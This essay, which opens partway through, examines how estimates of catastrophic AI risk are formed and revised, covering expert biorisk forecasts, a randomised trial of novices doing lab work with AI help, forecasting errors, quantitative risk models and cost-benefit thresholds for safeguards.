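| | Old adjustment | New adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Old inside view | 3.4% | 15.5% |
| New inside view | 4.1% | 17.4% |

The new evidence accounts for between 0.7 and 1.9 of the 14 points, depending on whether the change in evidence or the change in method is applied first, and the method accounts for the rest. The author also attributes most of the rise to the method and admits that the 60% weight is largely arbitrary. The type of average matters even more. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same weights, which is also a standard method, gives 4.9%. The two inputs also describe different events, since the superforecasters' figure is for AI killing at least 10% of humanity by 2050. The post shows that the author has become somewhat more worried,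 but most of the fivefold rise comes from how the estimate was calculated.

### A condition that had already come true

In 2025 *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reported a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. It asked for the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change under various conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

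| Condition | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures to stop users from bypassing a model's restrictions and a legal requirement for synthetic DNA makers to screen customers and orders. The experts expected the safeguards together to remove about 90% of the added risk.

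Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and the nonprofit SecureBio then ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

The experts gave the 0.3% and 1.5% figures in the same survey, so the higher figure is not a revision of the lower one. The 0.3% is their estimate of the overall risk, and the 1.5% is their estimate of the risk if the condition holds. For any one forecaster whose estimates are consistent, these figures imply that the condition has at most a 20% chance of holding, because a more likely condition would contribute more than 0.3% by itself. This limit applies only roughly to medians, but it fits a panel that expected the condition to be years away.

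The institute's next survey gives a reason for caution about replacing 0.3% with 1.5%, even though the condition for the higher estimate had come true. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, whom the institute surveyed some time after August 2025. Their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader event that also included outbreaks causing $1 trillion of damage. The comparison is imperfect because the two panels contained different people. But generalist forecasters and experts had given similar answers in the earlier study, so the mix of people is unlikely to explain the fivefold gap between 0.3% and 1.5%.

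The earlier panel was asked to imagine a result it didn't expect for years, and it may have pictured AI that had become more capable in every way. When o3 met the stated condition by passing the test, the world otherwise looked much the same. The experts' 1.5% may therefore have been an estimate for a different situation from the one that arose.

### What novices did in the laboratory

A test of written answers can't show whether AI helps someone handle cells and equipment. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model how someone might build a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the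 filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants any techniques. The researchers fixed their main measure in advance and judged success without knowing who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial doesn't show that AI made no difference. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

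Hong and colleagues found some signs of a benefit elsewhere in the data. Of the people with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. The people with AI also got further through the intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

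Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, those with AI became somewhat less confident in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Parry and colleagues had asked their panel to predict the result. The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. If 27% had been the true rate, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about 1 in a million. Virologists, who know the work best, gave the least accurate forecasts (30% without AI and 40% with it), and superforecasters gave the most accurate (8% and 16%).

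After learning the result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of epidemic risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That change is small compared with the panel's original disagreement, since the middle half of its forecasts had ranged from 0.005% to 1%. The range narrowed in the second survey, but the forecasters had also seen one another's answers by then, so their estimates may have converged without becoming more accurate.

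A small revision seems about right. The trial showed that the panel had been badly wrong about novices using mid-2025 AI, but the risk of an epidemic in 2028 also depends on trained biologists, accidents and later models. The forecasters expected a repeat of the trial to produce success rates of 7% with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models.

### Too low on benchmarks, too high in the laboratory

Those expectations may be too low if forecasters have underestimated AI progress in general. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and found that most predicted slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most.

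| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

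Todd blames his early misses partly on not knowing whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often forecast halfway between the old and new trends, and the new one continued. Other forecasters probably faced the same doubt, so the rows of the table are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones. He also chose which forecasts to discuss, though he reported one of his own that may prove too high.

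Other forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right. The survey's largest miss was on Cybench, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. This is a concern for anyone estimating harm, because Cybench tests hacking skills.

Capability forecasts were too low, but that still does not justify raising every harm estimate. Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests, but they overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. A harm estimate depends on both, so the two errors partly cancel. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now, which also suggests that test scores improve faster than real-world effects grow. No one knows how long this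 gap will last. Repeating the trial with current models would give better evidence about novices than any number of benchmark results.

### Models designed for updating

Some researchers have tried to make the link between test scores and harm explicit. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risk, set out an approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) and applied it to hacking in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025).

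The researchers choose a set of attack scenarios and use threat reports and past cases to estimate the risk of each when attackers make little or no use of AI. They represent each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each factor's probability depends on the factors that feed into it. Then they choose indicators, such as benchmark scores, and estimate how each score would change the factors. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied estimates in a Delphi study, in which people revise their answers after seeing the group's. The team also used AI models as estimators, and one expert checked the models' figures for implausible values.

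Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals attempt a certain attack 100 times a year and 5% of attempts succeed, giving five successes. Today's best AI scores 60 on a hacking test, and experts think an AI this capable raises attempts to 150 and the success rate to 8%, giving 12 successes. When a new model scores 80, they expect the success rate to reach 10% with attempts unchanged, so the estimate rises to 15. Readers can trace the revision to the higher success rate. If companies then report only six successful attacks, the experts have overestimated what a high score means in practice.

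Hacking suits this approach because, as Lohn points out, intrusions are common enough for analysts to collect statistics. Epidemics are too rare for that. In both fields, though, the weakest part of the model is the step from a score to its effect on real attacks, which analysts still estimate by judgement. The virologists who predicted a 40% success rate made the same kind of judgement. Putting that judgement in a network makes the error easier to find but doesn't reduce it.

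### Allowing for an unsound model

A decision-maker who doubts a model can use the formula from Ord and colleagues that weights its figure by the chance that it is sound. Suppose a model puts the risk of some disaster at 2%. The decision-maker gives the model a 70% chance of being sound, and thinks the risk is 10% if it isn't. The total is

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%.

The unsound case supplies 3 of the 4.4 points, so the total depends more on the decision-maker's guess than on the model. Changing the two guesses gives:

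| Chance that the model is sound | Total if the risk is otherwise 0.5% | Total if it is otherwise 10% | Total if it is otherwise 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.85% | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| 70% | 1.55% | 4.4% | 10.4% |
| 50% | 1.25% | 6% | 16% |

In the 0.5% column, the total falls as trust in the model falls. That column would be the right one if the model's most likely fault was exaggerating the danger, for example by assuming that everyone who gets good advice from AI will succeed in the laboratory. Doubt about a model nearly always raises an estimate of one in a billion, but an estimate of 2% could be too high or too low. A decision-maker who treats doubt as a reason to raise a 2% estimate has assumed that the model understates the danger.

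Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the chance that a model is sound by assessing three parts: the theory behind it, the model itself and the calculation. For an epidemic model, the theory might be that a lack of knowledge, rather than of practical skill, holds attackers back. The model is the particular chain of steps that the analysts chose. If the theory has a 90% chance of being good enough for the purpose, the model 82% given that theory, and the calculation 95%, the probability that all three are good enough is 0.9 × 0.82 × 0.95, or about 70%. In the Hong trial, participants with expert-level advice still failed at the lab work, which is evidence of a flaw in the theory that checking the calculation would not reveal.

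The risk is harder to estimate for the case where the model is unsound. One source for an estimate is a rival model that doesn't rely on the doubtful theory. Another is the range of figures from informed critics, including those who think the model exaggerates the risk.

A revision usually changes both a model's estimate and the chance that the model is sound. Suppose a decision-maker puts the risk at 10% if the model is unsound. Reviewers then find a fault, and the corrected model gives 6% instead of 2%. If the discovery also lowers the chance that the model is sound from 70% to 60%, the decision-maker's overall estimate rises from 4.4% (0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10%) to 7.6% (0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 10%). The published figure has tripled, but the decision-maker's estimate has risen by only about 70% because it already allowed for a fault.

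The formula can count the same doubt twice, as an insurer's loading can, if the original estimate already allows for it. Carlsmith, for example, tried to allow for his general suspicion of detailed stories about the future in his 5% estimate.

### Finding where the decision changes

The guesses matter less if the decision would be the same for all plausible values. Ord and colleagues show how to work backwards from an acceptable level of risk, using the example of a particle accelerator that critics feared might destroy the Earth. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed has to be below 0.15%. Readers can judge whether there is a good argument for a chance that low without knowing its exact value.

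The same approach works for AI. Suppose a regulator is considering a safeguard that would halve the risk of a human-caused epidemic, and that an epidemic would cost $1 trillion. The safeguard is worthwhile if the annual risk, p, satisfies

p > annual cost / (0.5 × $1 trillion).

A safeguard costing $500 million a year is worthwhile above 0.1%, and one costing $5 billion above 1%. These costs are invented, but the risk estimates below are the published medians:

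| Estimate | Annual risk | $500 million safeguard | $5 billion safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 study, no condition | 0.3% | Yes | No |
| 2025 study, AI matches virologists | 1.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Later panel, before the trial result | 0.3% | Yes | No |
| Later panel, after the trial result | 0.2% | Yes | No |
| Later panel, if half of novices succeeded | 1.3% | Yes | Yes |

Before making this comparison, the regulator should record each figure's version, event and year, the AI capability and safeguards it assumes, and whether the forecasters have already allowed for doubts about their models. Otherwise someone might compare the 0.4% estimate that assumes safeguards with the 1.5% estimate that doesn't, and wrongly report that the risk has fallen sharply.

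The cheap safeguard passes under every estimate in the table, so the regulator can adopt it without deciding which estimate is best. The lowest quarter of the later panel's original forecasts were 0.005% or less, so more than a quarter may have been below 0.1%. But expected losses depend on the average forecast, not on the median or the lowest. A quarter of the forecasts were 1% or more and another quarter were at least 0.3%, so the average was at least about 0.3%.

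For the expensive safeguard, the estimates fall on both sides of the limit, and past revisions are large enough to move an estimate across it, so the regulator should prefer steps it can reverse. Suppose its estimate is 0.3%, with a one-in-five chance that next year's evidence will raise it to 1.5% and a four-in-five chance that the evidence will lower it to almost nothing. Adopting the safeguard now would cost $5 billion a year and prevent expected losses of $1.5 billion. If the risk turned out to be 1.5%, the safeguard would prevent $7.5 billion, a net gain of $2.5 billion. There is a one-in-five chance of that gain, so drafting the rules and testing the equipment in advance, to allow quick adoption, is worth up to $500 million for each year the safeguard would be used.

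Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, nobody can recall the copies. If revised estimates of harm often cross the limit set for an irreversible choice like this, there is a good case for restricting access first and widening it later. Delay also does harm, such as slowing medical research, so the restriction should lapse on a set date unless somebody renews it.

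The regulator should also decide in advance what results would make it reconsider its decision, much as bank supervisors fix their response to a given number of bad days. Parry and colleagues asked their panel how hypothetical results would change its risk estimate, which gives the regulator most of what it needs. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI, compared with 5% without, the median estimate would be 0.7%. If 50% succeeded, it would be 1.3%. Assuming a straight line between those points, the estimate would reach 1% if about 38% succeeded. The regulator could announce that it will require the expensive safeguard if a trial finds that result.

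A benchmark would give an earlier but less reliable warning than a trial. A rule that imposed the expensive safeguard as soon as AI matched the virologists would have taken effect in April 2025, but the trial that summer found no clear benefit to novices. Trials are slow, though. This one ended in August 2025, and newer models were in use by the time its results appeared the following February. It makes sense to have a benchmark result trigger temporary restrictions and a new trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to keep the restrictions. Somebody also has to run the benchmark regularly, since experts who expected AI to reach this level only after 2030 would have had little reason to check in 2025.

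As with the statin thresholds, a limit that comes from costs and benefits can stay where it is when the forecasters change their method.

### The dispute over using the numbers at all

Some critics wouldn't do any of these calculations. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late, but argues that governments have to set priorities and can't act on every speculative danger, such as an alien invasion. The estimates of human extinction give this view plenty of support. They differ 250-fold between groups, one moved between 1% and 10% depending on its author's mood, and another would fall from 17% to 5% if a different kind of average were used.

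Lohn's more specific complaint is that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. He imagines a die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden ones. The visible faces suggest a 1 in 3 chance of rolling a star, but the evidence guarantees only that the chance is at least 1 in 6, which he calls the belief, and at most 4 in 6, which he calls the plausibility. Similarly, an expert who puts the risk of extinction at 25% may have strong evidence for exactly that figure, with both belief and plausibility at 25%, or may know almost nothing, with a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%. He wants policymakers to ask experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

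*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the opposing case, pointing out that the engineers who warned about Challenger had no large statistical trials either. Risk managers routinely work with contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement, and they have no alternative when they must choose, because doing nothing is also a choice. To the objection that a sufficiently terrible story could then justify banning anything, however unlikely the story, the paper replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. That reply is weaker than the rest of the argument, because the critics' whole point is that those claims shouldn't be taken at face value.

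The critics are right that nobody should set a budget by the difference between 5% and 10%, or read a trend into one person's changing P(doom). Their case is weaker for decisions where every serious estimate falls on the same side of the limit, as with the $500 million safeguard. An official who rejects that safeguard either believes the annual risk is below 0.1% or has some other reason, and refusing to discuss probabilities hides which.

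Officials can't decide on the $5 billion safeguard from the numbers alone, and Lohn's two questions are more useful than another survey. If an expert's belief is 0.1% and her plausibility is 99.7%, the 1% limit lies between them, and only new evidence will help. Until it arrives, the country goes without the safeguard. That may be the right choice, but the officials who make it should say what result would change their minds and who will look for it.
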